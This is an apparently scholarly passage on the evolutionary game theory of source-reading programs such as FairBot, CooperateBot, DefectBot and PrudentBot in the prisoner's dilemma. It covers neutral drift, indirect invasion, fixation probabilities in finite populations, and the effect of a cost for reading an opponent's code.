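Most CooperateBots that enter will therefore leave no lasting descendants, but if they keep arriving, about one in 67 will lead to a population that defectors can invade. In a population of size N, the probability that a given CooperateBot does this is about 3/(2N). A larger population is no safer from this if each program's chance of mutating stays the same, because it produces proportionally more CooperateBots.

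With exactly 67 CooperateBots, a single DefectBot earns 3 × 67/99, or 2.03, against 1.98 for a FairBot. This advantage is so slight that the DefectBot will probably be lost by chance. The danger grows if drift adds more CooperateBots, and from 67 there is a 67% chance that they drift all the way to replacing every FairBot.

The eight-program library has a second route to invasion. Duclaux and colleagues point out that CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot do equally well together but differ in what can invade them. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but no program in the library earns more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots. Of all possible mixes of the three, 16/27, or about 59%, satisfy the two conditions for equilibrium given earlier (CooperateBot's share c is at most 2/3, and 2c + 3t is at most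 2, where t is TitForTatBot's share). In the other 41%, DefectBot or OBot can gain. Under the replicator equation, the mix stops changing once all programs earn the same, so the equation does not model drift from mixes that meet the conditions to mixes that don't.

To check for this problem, a researcher can take the final population of each run, list the programs that tie with the residents, and vary their shares by hand. If some combination of shares lets another program earn more than the residents, drift can undo the outcome of that run.

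### What a steady supply of defectors does

A few defectors make a cooperative population safer, because FairBot's lead over CooperateBot equals the share of defectors. Suppose newcomers keep the number of DefectBots at five in a population of 100, and each program leaves copies in proportion to the exponential of its payoff. CooperateBot then has a constant disadvantage of 5/99, and its chance of drifting from one copy to 67 drops from 1.5% without DefectBots to about 0.2%. With only one DefectBot always present, the chance would be about 1%.

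In a very large population, selection can balance the arrival of newcomers. Suppose newcomers replace a small fraction m of the population in each time unit, with the three types equally common among them. DefectBots then arrive at a rate of m/3, and selection removes them at a rate of 2 − 3c, so their share settles at about m/(6 − 9c). Substituting this into the equation for CooperateBot gives 7c² − 8c + 2 = 0. The only solution below two thirds is c ≈ 0.37, so the population settles at about 37% CooperateBot and 63% FairBot, well short of the two-thirds threshold. The inflow m cancels out because faster mutation brings in more CooperateBots but also more of the DefectBots that limit their share.

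The robot study found the same contrast between small and large populations. It also included a simulation of a simpler game with three genotypes, one of them a reciprocator, in which any genotype could mutate into any other. Small populations cycled between cooperation and defection, while large ones settled into a stable mix dominated by cooperation.

More evidence comes from repeated games. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* examines always cooperate, always defect and Tit for Tat. These correspond to the three types here, except that Tit for Tat loses the first round to a defector and FairBot loses nothing. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that mutation promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and notes that much of the literature assumes mutation is vanishingly rare. *Simple evolution drives direct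 reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that mutation helps populations find cooperative equilibria and makes those equilibria more robust against neutral invasions.

None of these models involves programs that read code, but the same mechanism applies to them too. A test that introduces each defector only after the last one has vanished will overstate how easily CooperateBot drifts in if defectors arrive more often in the setting being modeled. Keeping defectors permanently present will understate it if they are rare in that setting.

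### Indirect invasion

A newcomer with no advantage can thus help one that has an advantage to invade. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) examines this process in games with no evolutionarily stable strategy. These games may still have neutrally stable strategies, meaning that no rare newcomer does better than the residents, though some may do equally well. Neutrally stable strategies can differ greatly in how long they last, depending on whether the newcomers that tie with them allow others to invade.

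FairBot is neutrally stable. Any program that gets 2 from FairBot must cooperate with it, so FairBot gets 2 in return, and no program can average more than 2 against its own copies. But FairBot is not robust against indirect invasions, which a check for neutral stability would miss. CooperateBot can drift into the population, and DefectBot can then invade by exploiting CooperateBot.

García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that this problem is unavoidable in repeated games where players are likely enough to meet again and individual and collective interests conflict. Every equilibrium of such a game admits a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. Such sequences of mutants cause the swings between cooperation and defection in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Boyd and Lorberbaum had already shown that no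 pure strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable if several kinds of mutant can be present at once.

Their theorem doesn't carry over to program games, and CliqueBot is the counterexample. In a repeated game, players react only to each other's moves. A strategy also specifies what to do after moves the residents never make, and a mutant can change those instructions without being detected. For instance, a Tit for Tat player that loses its ability to retaliate gets the same payoff as before until a defector arrives. In a program game, players can read these instructions. CliqueBot reacts to any difference in them, so it has no neutral entrants and an indirect invasion cannot begin, but it also shuts out harmless variants.

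FairBot ignores most of what it could read in an opponent's source code. Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents such as FairBot treat any two opponents alike if the formal system can prove that they always behave alike. FairBot goes further and treats CooperateBot like another FairBot, even though the two behave differently towards defectors. Ignoring such differences allows FairBot to cooperate with programs written in other ways, but it also allows CooperateBot to drift into a population of FairBots.

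Some indirect invasions do no lasting damage. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. JustBot ties with FairBot and can drift into a population of FairBots. They also describe a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. This program gets 3 from each JustBot and 2 from each FairBot, so in a mix of the two it has an advantage as soon as a single JustBot is present, with no two-thirds threshold. But it gets 0 from its own copies, so once it has driven out the JustBots, it earns less than FairBot and its share shrinks too. FairBots keep cooperating with each other throughout. To judge such a path, one therefore has to follow it to the end, beyond the point where a second newcomer can enter.

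### PrudentBot as a remedy

PrudentBot can keep CooperateBot out more directly, by exploiting it. Its advantage over FairBot is that it can do this even when no defectors are present.

PrudentBot can also eliminate CooperateBot from a population in which CooperateBot has already drifted far. In a mix of CooperateBot and FairBot, with shares c and f, a rare PrudentBot earns 3c + 2f, or 2 + c. As PrudentBot spreads, the ratio (3p + c)/f stays constant, where p is its share. Starting from 90% CooperateBot, 10% FairBot and a trace of PrudentBot, the ratio is 9, so the population ends with 75% PrudentBot and 25% FairBot. The average payoff never drops below 1.66, whereas it fell to 0.40 when DefectBot invaded the same mix.

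PrudentBot does not take over completely, because once there is nobody left to exploit, it only ties with FairBot. That tie leaves a gap in the remedy. The table lists the neutral entrants for each of the five reference programs as a resident, except CooperateBot, which others can invade directly.

| Resident | Programs that tie with it when rare | What they make room for |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | FairBot, PrudentBot, CliqueBot | More of their own copies |
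| FairBot | CooperateBot, PrudentBot | DefectBot, if CooperateBot passes two thirds |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | CooperateBot, if no PrudentBots remain |
| CliqueBot | None | Nothing |

A population can therefore drift from PrudentBot to FairBot, then from FairBot to CooperateBot, after which DefectBot invades. In a population of 100 PrudentBots, a single FairBot newcomer has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing them all. CooperateBot earns 3p less than the others as long as any PrudentBots are left, so it can drift freely only once they are gone. If a PrudentBot then reappears, it has an advantage over FairBot equal to CooperateBot's share, and it may remove the CooperateBots before they reach two thirds of the population. This path is longer than the one that starts from FairBot and can be interrupted at more points.

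Oesterheld proved that any two versions of a generalized PrudentBot cooperate with each other, whatever the value of the parameter that distinguishes them. This helps programs written by different people cooperate, but it also means that selection favors neither version in a population containing only those two.

Adding tests doesn't prevent this drift. A version of PrudentBot could also require its opponent to defect against CooperateBot. FairBot would fail this test, and the new program should still cooperate with its own copy, given a strong enough formal system. But the ordinary PrudentBot would pass, so the population could drift to PrudentBot and continue drifting from there.

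A nearly naive program can also drift into a population of PrudentBots without FairBot's help. Suppose it defects only against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everyone else. It then passes both of PrudentBot's tests and gets 2 in every match with PrudentBots and its own copies. A DefectBot with an added comment gets 3 from this program and 0 from PrudentBot, so it can invade once the nearly naive program exceeds two thirds of the population. In a population of 100, the chance that a single copy of the nearly naive program spreads this far is again about 1.5%. The program is simpler than PrudentBot, so a model that generates programs at random should not rule it out, although Barasz and colleagues would presumably call it contrived, since they do not expect JustBot to arise naturally either.

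All of this concerns the unlimited PrudentBot. If length-limited PrudentBots turn out to defect against their own copies, a population of them earns no more than a population of DefectBots.

### Gauthier, Danielson and the exploitation of naive cooperators

Philosophers argued about this remedy long before PrudentBot. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that rational self-interest can lead to a kind of morality. He defended the constrained maximizer, a player that forgoes the gain from defecting against those who will cooperate, but does not cooperate with those who would exploit it. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, calls this player a conditional cooperator. It is close to FairBot.

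Peter Danielson thought that Gauthier had not taken his argument far enough. If the aim is to do as well as possible, he reasoned, it makes sense to exploit people who would cooperate anyway. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator therefore cooperates only with players whose own cooperation is conditional. Philipps gives the example of a merchant who charges a fair price only if the customer bargains for it. A conditional cooperator would charge everyone the fair price.

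Philipps sorts such rules into levels. A level-zero player cooperates or defects unconditionally. A first-level rule responds to the other player's expected action, as Gauthier's does, and a second-level rule responds to the other player's first-level rule. Danielson's rule needs the second level, because an unconditional cooperator and a conditional one take the same action towards a cooperative player. Barasz and colleagues later proved, similarly, that a modal agent cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how its opponent acts towards it. To do both, it has to consider how the opponent acts towards a third program, and PrudentBot uses DefectBot for this.

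*The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson, 1988), a review of Gauthier's book, also described "selfsame" cooperation, in which a player cooperates with anyone committed to the same principle. Danielson wrote this in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program looks for the relevant rule in the other player's code without running that code, so two such players avoid an endless regress. The rest of the code can differ, so the program is less strict than CliqueBot. Danielson admitted that reciprocal cooperation had not yet faced "the unexpected deviousness that a tournament brings out" and invited readers to take part in one. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built players for tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and other games.

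Gauthier (1988), in *Moral Artifice*, replied to Danielson's review and two others. According to Philipps, Gauthier objected that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Danielson answered with the evolutionary argument that conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors by supporting the naive cooperators that defectors prey on, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both naive cooperators and defectors. Using an example from Gauthier, Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in a field so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

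In the three-type game, Danielson's argument is right about the mechanism but leaves out the threshold. CooperateBots can make up as much as two thirds of the population without letting defectors invade, provided the rest are FairBots. Below that level, defectors couldn't invade immediately anyway, so PrudentBot's exploitation of CooperateBots only stops the drift early. That may be useful in a small population with few defectors, but a large population with a steady supply of defectors can limit CooperateBot's spread without PrudentBot.

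Philipps objects on moral grounds that the argument becomes repugnant when applied to people instead of rabbits, because following it would mean getting rid of careless people so that swindlers have fewer victims. Philipps concludes that a state that followed this reasoning would have given up as a moral entity. An evolutionary model cannot resolve this objection, because it only shows which rules spread. The objection has less force for programs whose elimination harms nobody, but whether anyone is harmed depends on whom the program acts for. If CooperateBot acts for a trusting customer, the customer bears the loss.

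Philipps also raises the practical problem that when two of Danielson's players meet, neither can safely cooperate first, because each would exploit an unconditional cooperator. Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule does not determine what they do, and reports that Danielson had proposed a more restricted version. Löb's theorem lets the unlimited PrudentBot resolve the standoff without such a default, but the problem remains for programs with limited proofs.

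Philipps also argues that readiness to exploit can be less rational than it looks, since bargaining takes time. The sociologist Max Weber attributed the success of department stores in the United States partly to fixed low prices, which customers could rely on without haggling. Other players may also punish an exploiter, as with a third-level rule Philipps describes that defects against Danielson's cooperator and cooperates with everyone else.

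TitForTatBot similarly cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. In a mix of FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a rare PrudentBot gains one point from each CooperateBot and loses two for each TitForTatBot, so it scores 2 + c − 2t on average, where c and t are the population shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Exploiting CooperateBots therefore raises PrudentBot's score only if they are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

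Barasz and colleagues object to FairBot because it "wastes utility" on CooperateBot. This objection concerns the payoff in a single match, unlike Danielson's evolutionary argument. They allow two exceptions in their cold virus example. If a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. And if someone cared about viruses nearly as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. The paper acknowledges that both exceptions fit people much better than viruses. It therefore supports exploiting a CooperateBot that has no moral claims, but it gives no evidence that exploitation protects a population from defectors.

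In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) returned to the subject, using simulations to test a conjecture by the economists Sethi and Somanathan. They had found that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive selection but suspected that fewer would survive in competition with each other. The simulated players differed in how strongly they responded to others' altruism, and they played a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but not sufficient. Some populations raced towards the "moral high ground", while others went through unstable cycles of preferences. In some models, hierarchies formed in which cooperators exploited fellow cooperators. Removing the naive players therefore need not end the competition, because the remaining cooperators can still differ in whom they are willing to exploit.

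## Estimating how long a finite population spends in each state

Drift can carry a population from FairBot to CooperateBot, and DefectBot can then take over. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how long cooperation takes to return. We cannot estimate either from the replicator equation, because it does not include drift.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the equation from a finite population and show that it leaves out random changes. In a finite population, a type's share changes partly through selection, which depends on payoff differences, and partly at random. The random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the population size N grows, so ignoring it introduces little error in a large population where one type has a clearly higher payoff. When two types have equal payoffs, the selection part is zero and only the random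 part changes their shares.

### Fixation probabilities

The fixation probability is the chance that one copy of a new type takes over a finite population. To calculate it, one needs a rule for how programs spread. A common choice is pairwise imitation. At each step, the model draws two programs at random and replaces the first with a copy of the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(w(π₁ − π₂))),

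where π₁ and π₂ are their average payoffs and w is the intensity of selection. If w is 0, payoffs make no difference and the probability is always one half. If w is 1, a program that earns one point less than the other gives way with probability 0.73, and a program that earns one point more still gives way with probability 0.27.

Suppose there are j copies of a newcomer A and N − j copies of a resident B. Programs do not play against themselves, so the average payoffs are

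π(A) = [(j − 1) u(A, A) + (N − j) u(A, B)] / (N − 1)

π(B) = [j u(B, A) + (N − j − 1) u(B, B)] / (N − 1).

Let γⱼ be the probability that the number of As falls at the next step, divided by the probability that it rises. Under pairwise imitation, γⱼ = e^(−w(π(A) − π(B))). A's chance of eventually taking over increases with each extra copy, and the increase from j to j + 1 copies is γⱼ times the increase from j − 1 to j. All the increases add up to 1, since the chance is 0 with no copies and 1 with N copies. The first increase, which is the fixation probability, is therefore

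ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ),

with k running from 1 to N − 1. If the two types always tie, every γ is 1 and ρ is 1/N.

Another common rule is the Moran process, in which programs reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each copy replaces a random program. If fitness is the exponential of w times the payoff π, this rule gives the same γⱼ and the same fixation probabilities. Many studies instead use the fitness 1 − w + wπ, which can be negative when S = -1 and w is above one half.

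The choice of rule also affects comparisons with the replicator equation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) compares four rules and notes that only pairwise imitation in the form above does not reproduce the equation in very large populations. With two types, this rule gives the same direction of change as the equation but a different speed.

### A worked example with 100 programs

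The table applies the formula to FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, with N = 100, w = 1 and no cost for reading code. The third column gives the newcomer's payoff minus the resident's when there are j copies of the newcomer.

| Resident | Newcomer | Payoff difference | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 0 | 0.010 |
| CooperateBot | FairBot | 0 | 0.010 |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 102/99 | 0.643 |
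| DefectBot | FairBot | 2(j − 1)/99 | 0.102 |
| DefectBot | CooperateBot | −102/99 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| FairBot | DefectBot | −2(99 − j)/99 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

DefectBot's lead over CooperateBot is the same however many copies of each there are. Every γ is therefore e^(−102/99), or 0.357, and a single DefectBot's fixation probability among CooperateBots is almost exactly 1 − 0.357, or 0.643. A single FairBot has no lead over DefectBot, and with two copies FairBot's lead is only 2/99. The sum in the formula is then 8.84, which gives FairBot a fixation probability of 1/9.84. That is ten times the chance of a neutral newcomer, but nine out of ten FairBots that appear among DefectBots leave no lasting descendants.

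If mutations are so rare that each newcomer takes over or dies out before the next one appears, the population is uniform nearly all the time, and its history is a series of jumps from one uniform population to another. These jumps form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, show that as mutations become rarer, the share of time a population spends in each state approaches the chain's long-run distribution. The probability of jumping from B to A is proportional to the rate at which A arises among Bs, multiplied by A's fixation probability. A library of n programs requires n(n − 1) fixation probabilities, all of which come from the payoff table.

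Let each newcomer be equally likely to be either of the two absent programs. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. If f, c and d are the shares of time spent at FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, this means that

- 0.010 f = (0.010 + 0.643) c
- 0.643 c = 0.102 d.

The population therefore spends 89.9% of its time at FairBot, 1.4% at CooperateBot and 8.7% at DefectBot, and the average payoff is about 1.83. On average, a population of FairBots lasts until 200 newcomers have appeared, a population of CooperateBots until three have appeared, and a population of DefectBots until 20 have appeared.

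CooperateBot is rarely present, but it accounts for almost all of the defection. Without it, a population with only FairBot and DefectBot would spend practically all its time at FairBot. When the library contains only two programs, A and B, the share of time spent at A is ρ(A)/(ρ(A) + ρ(B)), a formula that *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) derives for a more general setting.

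### How population size and selection intensity change the result

| N | w | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 97% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 74% | 7% | 19% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Larger populations spend a larger share of their time at FairBot, because CooperateBot's chance of replacing FairBot by drift falls in proportion to 1/N, while FairBot's chance of replacing DefectBot falls only in proportion to 1/√N. Unless selection is very weak, a population spends about ½√(π/(wN)) times as long at DefectBot as at FairBot (where π ≈ 3.14). A state is called stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends there stays above zero as mutations become ever rarer. Fudenberg and Imhof's result implies that all three uniform states are stochastically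 stable at every population size, so stochastic stability does not distinguish between them. A population of 100 spends a tenth of its time at CooperateBot or DefectBot, however rare mutations are. FairBot's share approaches 100% only as N grows.

Stronger selection also favors FairBot, but the effect has a limit. The first FairBot among DefectBots earns no more than they do, so it is as likely to disappear as to produce a second copy. Its fixation probability therefore cannot exceed one half, and a population of 100 can spend at most about 97% of its time at FairBot.

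When selection is weak, payoffs hardly matter and the result mostly reflects which programs are in the library. At w = 0.01, the population spends 68% of its time in the two cooperative states. With no selection (w = 0), it would spend two thirds of its time there, because two of the three programs cooperate with their own copies. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, make this objection to models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one defecting strategy and two cooperative ones. A researcher who reports a level of cooperation should therefore also report the level at w = 0.

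### Cycles in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found the corresponding cycle in a repeated game. The strategies are always defect, always cooperate and Tit for Tat, whose payoff is slightly reduced because it is more complex. Unconditional cooperators therefore do better than Tit for Tat in a population that uses Tit for Tat. Defectors in turn do better than unconditional cooperators. Only a population of defectors can drive out both of the other strategies when they are rare, so always defect is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any switch lowers a player's payoff). Deterministic theory for infinitely large populations would predict defection.

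In finite populations with mutation, Imhof and colleagues found cycles from always defect to Tit for Tat, then to always cooperate and back to always defect. The population can still spend almost all its time at Tit for Tat, because it can pass through the other states quickly.

Fudenberg and Imhof later worked out when this happens in a version without the complexity cost. They added a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. If the game has a finite number of rounds, losing the first round to a defector lowers Tit for Tat's average payoff, so Tit for Tat has an advantage only once a certain share of the population uses it. That share amounts to more players as the population grows, and so many are extremely unlikely to appear by chance. Very large populations therefore spend nearly all their time at always defect.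 If the number of rounds is infinite, the first-round loss doesn't affect the average payoff, and large populations spend their time at the reciprocal strategies instead.

With infinitely many rounds and 2R > T + P, as with the payoffs used here, the population spends two thirds of its time in Tit for Tat and one third in win-stay, lose-shift. Defectors nearly always give way to Tit for Tat, which win-stay, lose-shift then replaces by drift. Either Tit for Tat or always cooperate can replace win-stay, lose-shift by drift, so the population spends half as much time in that state as in Tit for Tat.

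The case of a large but finite number of rounds connects the two results. At a range of intermediate population sizes, the population still spends nearly all its time playing the reciprocal strategies. Fudenberg and Imhof proved this, confirming a conjecture by Imhof and colleagues. The population must be large enough for selection to outweigh drift, but small enough for Tit for Tat to pass its threshold by chance.

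García and Traulsen simulated the three original strategies without the complexity cost, in a population of 20. The population spent much of its time in mixes of Tit for Tat and always cooperate, and defectors invaded when drift had made unconditional cooperators common enough. This version is the closest to the example in which reading has no cost. In the original model, which includes the complexity cost, selection favors replacing Tit for Tat with always cooperate, as it does for programs when reading has a cost.

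### What carries over to programs that read code

The cycle keeps the same order, with FairBot in place of Tit for Tat. The proof-based FairBot corresponds to Tit for Tat in the infinitely repeated game because it loses nothing to DefectBot and has no threshold to pass. This is why large populations favor it.

The simulating FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, corresponds to Tit for Tat with a finite number of rounds. For ε = 0.05 and w = 1, a population of 100 spends 87% of its time at this FairBot, and a population of 1,000 spends 91%, but a population of 10,000 spends only about 7%. At that size, the 2.6% threshold is more than 260 programs, and a single newcomer's chance of taking over is about 7 in a million, compared with 100 in a million for a neutral newcomer.

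The one-third rule, a well-known rule of thumb that Traulsen and Hauert explain, gives the wrong answer here. Under this rule, a newcomer is more likely than a neutral one to take over if its threshold is below a third of the population. The rule holds only when selection is so weak that N times w is much less than 1, and here N times w is 10,000.

These figures also assume that every program earns exactly its average payoff, which may not hold when programs act at random. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated takeovers for all pairs of 164 strategies for the repeated game, 1,000 times for each starting mix, in populations of 2 to 14. They checked the formula against the simulations for two pairs. It matched for two deterministic strategies but not for two that involved chance. The payoff table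 is enough for programs that always act the same way towards a given opponent. For the simulating FairBot, simulating the individual matches is safer unless each program plays many of them before it can be replaced.

Win-stay, lose-shift and PrudentBot also differ in how they come to exploit unconditional cooperators. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, explains that unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of Tit for Tat players but not into one that uses win-stay, lose-shift (there called Pavlov). A Pavlov player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting, because the cooperator never retaliates. Without mistakes, Pavlov and unconditional cooperators always cooperate with each other, which is why they tie in Fudenberg and Imhof's model. PrudentBot doesn't need a mistake to identify a CooperateBot, because it can read its code.

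Adding the unlimited PrudentBot to the worked example reduces the time at DefectBot from 8.7% to 0.9%. The population then spends 63% of its time at PrudentBot and 36% at FairBot. Part of the drop in time at DefectBot comes from having a second reader in the library, which makes newcomers among DefectBots more likely to be readers. Adding another version of FairBot instead would reduce the time at DefectBot to 4.5%. The rest of the drop comes from PrudentBot exploiting CooperateBots.

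### Simple programs arise more often than readers

So far, we have assumed that all types of newcomer are equally likely. This is a reasonable starting point for strategies of similar complexity, and García and Traulsen recommend comparing strategies that are computationally equivalent. FairBot and DefectBot are far from equivalent, because DefectBot needs only one instruction while FairBot has to search for proofs. Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem allows a different mutation rate for each pair of types, so the chain can account for this difference in complexity.

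With N = 100 and w = 1, the time at DefectBot divided by the time at FairBot is approximately

0.098 × (rate at which CooperateBots arise among FairBots) / (rate at which FairBots arise among DefectBots),

as long as DefectBots arise among CooperateBots at least about as often as FairBots do. If the two rates in the formula are equal, we get the earlier result. If CooperateBots arise ten times as often as FairBots, the population spends about half its time at DefectBot, and if they arise a hundred times as often, 91%. A larger population offsets some of this bias. At a ratio of a hundred to one, FairBot gets 9% of the time in a population of 100, 26% in a population of 1,000 and 53% in a population of 10,000.

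The ratio could easily be large if mutations are random edits. Deleting FairBot's search and leaving only the instruction to cooperate produces a CooperateBot, but no comparably small edit turns a DefectBot into a FairBot. The simulated robots described earlier are an extreme case, since reciprocators never arose spontaneously among them. The ratio could be much smaller if people write new programs deliberately or copy source-reading programs from other populations. The payoff table doesn't contain this ratio, so the 90% figure for FairBot is only as reliable as the assumption that all newcomers are equally likely.

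### Frequent mutation

The chain also assumes that the population becomes uniform again before the next newcomer arrives. Under pairwise imitation, Traulsen and Hauert's formula for fixation times gives an average of 2N(N − 1) steps for a neutral newcomer that takes over, such as CooperateBot replacing FairBot. For 100 programs, this is 19,800 steps. If one step in a thousand produces a mutation, about 20 more newcomers arrive during that time.

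Some of these newcomers will be DefectBots, which limit how far CooperateBot can spread by drift. Even if the DefectBots spread, the remaining FairBots can restore cooperation without waiting for a new FairBot to appear. Both effects make defection less common than the chain predicts. If mutation is very frequent, however, all three types remain common regardless of their payoffs.

In large populations, the two approaches give quite different results. In the chain, the population spends nearly all its time at FairBot, whereas the earlier calculation, with a steady inflow of newcomers, gave a lasting mix of 37% CooperateBot and 63% FairBot. Fudenberg and Imhof warn that the order of the limits matters. They first make mutations rare and then make the population large. In the opposite order, the population need not consist almost entirely of one type. For a population of 10,000, the chain is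 appropriate only if mutations are much rarer than one in 200 million steps.

### Populations that stay mixed

Some pairs of programs won't produce a uniform population in any realistic time, because each program does better when it is rare. DBot and CupodBot, from the library of Duclaux and colleagues, are such a pair. Each gets a payoff of 2 against the other and 0 against its own copies, so selection keeps pushing the population towards equal numbers. With 100 programs and w = 1, the mix lasts around 10²³ steps on average before one program disappears. Traulsen and Hauert note that in such cases this time grows exponentially with both population size and the intensity of selection.

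Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem holds for these pairs, but only at mutation rates too low for the result to be of practical use. At any ordinary rate, a third program will arrive while the population is still mixed. For instance, DupocBot earns 3 against both DBot and CupodBot under the convention for undecided searches, so it would quickly invade a mixed population of the two. The chain cannot represent this invasion because it has no state for a mixed population.

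Before using the chain, a researcher should therefore search the payoff table for pairs of programs A and B with u(A, B) > u(B, B) and u(B, A) > u(A, A). If the population is likely to reach a mix of two such programs, it is better to simulate the whole population at the mutation rate of interest and record each program's average share over time.

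## Adding the cost of reading, proving and simulating

So far, FairBot has lost no points for reading its opponents' code. But searching for a proof or running another program takes computing time, which CooperateBot and DefectBot avoid because they ignore their opponents' code. Suppose a program that reads its opponent's code loses k points in every match.

The size of k depends on the method and on how much computing time reduces the payoff. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies a program's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of computing steps, and suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ, a billion steps reduce the payoff by 0.1% and 100 billion steps reduce it by about 10%. A FairBot that tried every possible proof would soon lose much more, because an alphabet of only ten symbols already allows 100 billion strings of 11 symbols, and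 useful proofs are far longer. Practical programs that read their opponents' code therefore need a faster method. Contests often set a time limit instead of discounting the payoff, so reading has no penalty unless a program exceeds the limit, in which case it may lose the whole match.

Even a tiny cost changes the two-player result. Two FairBots earn 2 − k each, and a player who switches to CooperateBot earns 2, so two FairBots are no longer a program equilibrium. Two PrudentBots are not one either, since a player can switch to FairBot and save the cost of the second test. Two CliqueBots are still an equilibrium, because a player who saves the cost of comparing texts gets at most 0. Fortnow's programs also compare texts first. If the texts differ, they simulate the opponent and choose the action that hurts it most. With δ close enough to 1, such programs preserve Tennenholtz's result that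 equilibria exist for a wide range of payoffs. Fortnow also gives a game in which this fails. One player would get 1 point from following a joint plan, but can get the same point by choosing a fixed action immediately, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

### The three-type game with a reading cost

Let c, d and f again be the shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. The average payoffs are now

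- CooperateBot: 2 − 3d
- DefectBot: 3c
- FairBot: 2(1 − d) − k.

FairBot's lead over CooperateBot is d − k. When reading was free, CooperateBots could spread among FairBots only by drift. Now selection favors CooperateBots whenever DefectBots make up less than k of the population. With k = 0.1, five DefectBots in a population of 100 are no longer enough to protect FairBot, and it would take ten.

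DefectBot becomes evolutionarily stable in this game because a rare FairBot among DefectBots earns −k while the DefectBots earn 0. FairBots do better than DefectBots only if 2f > k, so their share of the population, f, must exceed k/2 before it can grow. For k = 0.1, this entry barrier is 5%.

If k is below 2/3, there is one mix of all three types in which everyone earns the same:

c = 2/3 − k, d = k, f = 1/3.

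With k = 0.1, this is 56.7% CooperateBot, 10% DefectBot and 33.3% FairBot, and everyone earns 1.7. The mix is unstable, so after a small disturbance the population circles it in widening loops. Each loop takes about 27 time units and more than doubles the population's distance from the mix. Under a replicator equation with three types, a population cannot settle into a permanent cycle around an unstable mix like this one, and the only stable end state is all DefectBot. Almost every path that starts with all three types therefore ends in defection.

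Suppose a population starts with 98% FairBots, 1% CooperateBots and 1% DefectBots, with k = 0.1. The DefectBots nearly vanish at first, while the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots grows by about 10% per time unit. After about 52 time units, CooperateBots make up 65.5% of the population, enough for DefectBots to start gaining. By time 133, DefectBots are back at 1%, and only about one program in 6,000 is a FairBot, far below the 5% needed to recover after the DefectBots have taken over. Before the DefectBots rebound, their share falls below one in 10³⁰, so in any real population they would have died out and would have to arrive again. The order of events would be the same, but the timing would depend on the newcomers.

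Fortnow's percentage cost hurts FairBot more in a cooperative population, because payoffs there are higher. His model requires nonnegative payoffs, so we add 1 to each of ours. If reading takes 10% of a FairBot's payoff, FairBot beats CooperateBot only when more than 25% of the population defects. Its entry barrier among DefectBots is almost unchanged, at 5.6%.

### Why very small costs led to opposite conclusions

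Economists long argued about small costs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They modeled strategies as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of internal states, and measured complexity by the number of states. In *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1992) used complexity to break ties between machines with equal payoffs and found that evolution selects cooperation. In the 1991 working version, a population can consist entirely of Tat for Tit, a machine that defects first and then cooperates with its copies.

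Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same machines and the same kind of tie-breaking. Under the standard definition of evolutionary stability, only the machine that always defects is stable. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, had replaced the tie-breaker with a small positive cost and found that a wide range of outcomes was possible. Volij argues that these differences come from the definitions of stability rather than from how the models treat costs.

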